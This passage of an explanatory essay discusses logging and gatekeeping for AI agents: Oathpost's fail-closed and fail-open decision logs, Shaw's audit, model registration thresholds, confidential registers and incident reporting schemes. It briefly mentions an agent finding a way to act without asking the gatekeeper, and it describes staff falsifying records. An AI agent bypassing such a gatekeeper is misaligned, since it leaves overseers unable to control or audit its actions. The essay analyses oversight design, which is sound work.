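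The log listed some actions that never happened. In 4,548 cases the decision arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client software would have timed out. If the client was set to fail closed, it would have blocked the action even though the logged decision was "allow". An auditor can therefore use the log to look for unauthorised actions but shouldn't use it to count completed ones.

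Shaw's result of zero is good evidence about accidental faults in this system, though Shaw built both the system and the checking program. It doesn't cover a dishonest operator who deletes recent entries, or an agent that finds a way to act without asking, which is the gatekeeper problem again. Fail-closed recording would suit payments, emails to outsiders and changes to official files, provided the agent has no other way to carry them out. A cloud provider could apply the same rule to training by refusing to start a very large run until the customer has registered it.

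### Objections to strict enforcement

**Blocked legitimate use.** While the database was down after a crash, Shaw's system failed to answer 90% of the valid requests from agents set to fail closed. This does no harm if it delays a marketing email, but it might if it delays an emergency prescription. Oathpost can instead fail open, letting the action proceed and saving a note on the agent's side that it ran without a decision, so the gap is declared. This is a sensible compromise for emergencies and for actions that are easy to reverse, provided somebody reviews the notes. Oathpost does this by default, so customers who want the stricter guarantee have to set their agents to fail closed.

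A form that takes a week to complete burdens a five-person company far more than it burdens Google. Hadfield and colleagues avoid most of this problem with their size threshold, but small developers could still suffer if cautious cloud providers demanded proof from everybody. A one-page declaration that a model is below the threshold would limit their paperwork and give inspectors something to check.

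Confidentiality makes a register harder to test. Certificate Transparency publishes every web address in a certificate, which can reveal the names of a company's internal servers or unreleased products. A confidential AI register avoids such disclosures, but outsiders can't compare it with other records. Publishing each model's name and registration number while keeping its training methods secret would allow most of the useful comparisons. For agents' logs, Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to check the claim. Figuera's receipts contain fingerprints of the agent's requests instead of their text.

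The most serious objection to strict rules is that they push activity out of sight. A developer can move a training run from a rented data centre to its own, a company can switch from a hosted model to one it downloads, and staff can decide that an awkward event wasn't an incident. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records, put events into more flattering categories, or falsified entries.

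Hadfield and colleagues see an advantage in a simple registration rule because a company that evades it marks itself out for investigation. That is true only if somebody finds the company by other means, since it won't be in the register. Hadfield and colleagues also expect most or all of those who comply to mean no harm. A ban therefore also needs inspections and second-party reports.

Regulators can also reduce the risk of reporting for the person who files. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could reveal near misses, which SB 53 mostly doesn't require developers to report, but it would do little to encourage reports of incidents that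 expose the company to a large lawsuit.
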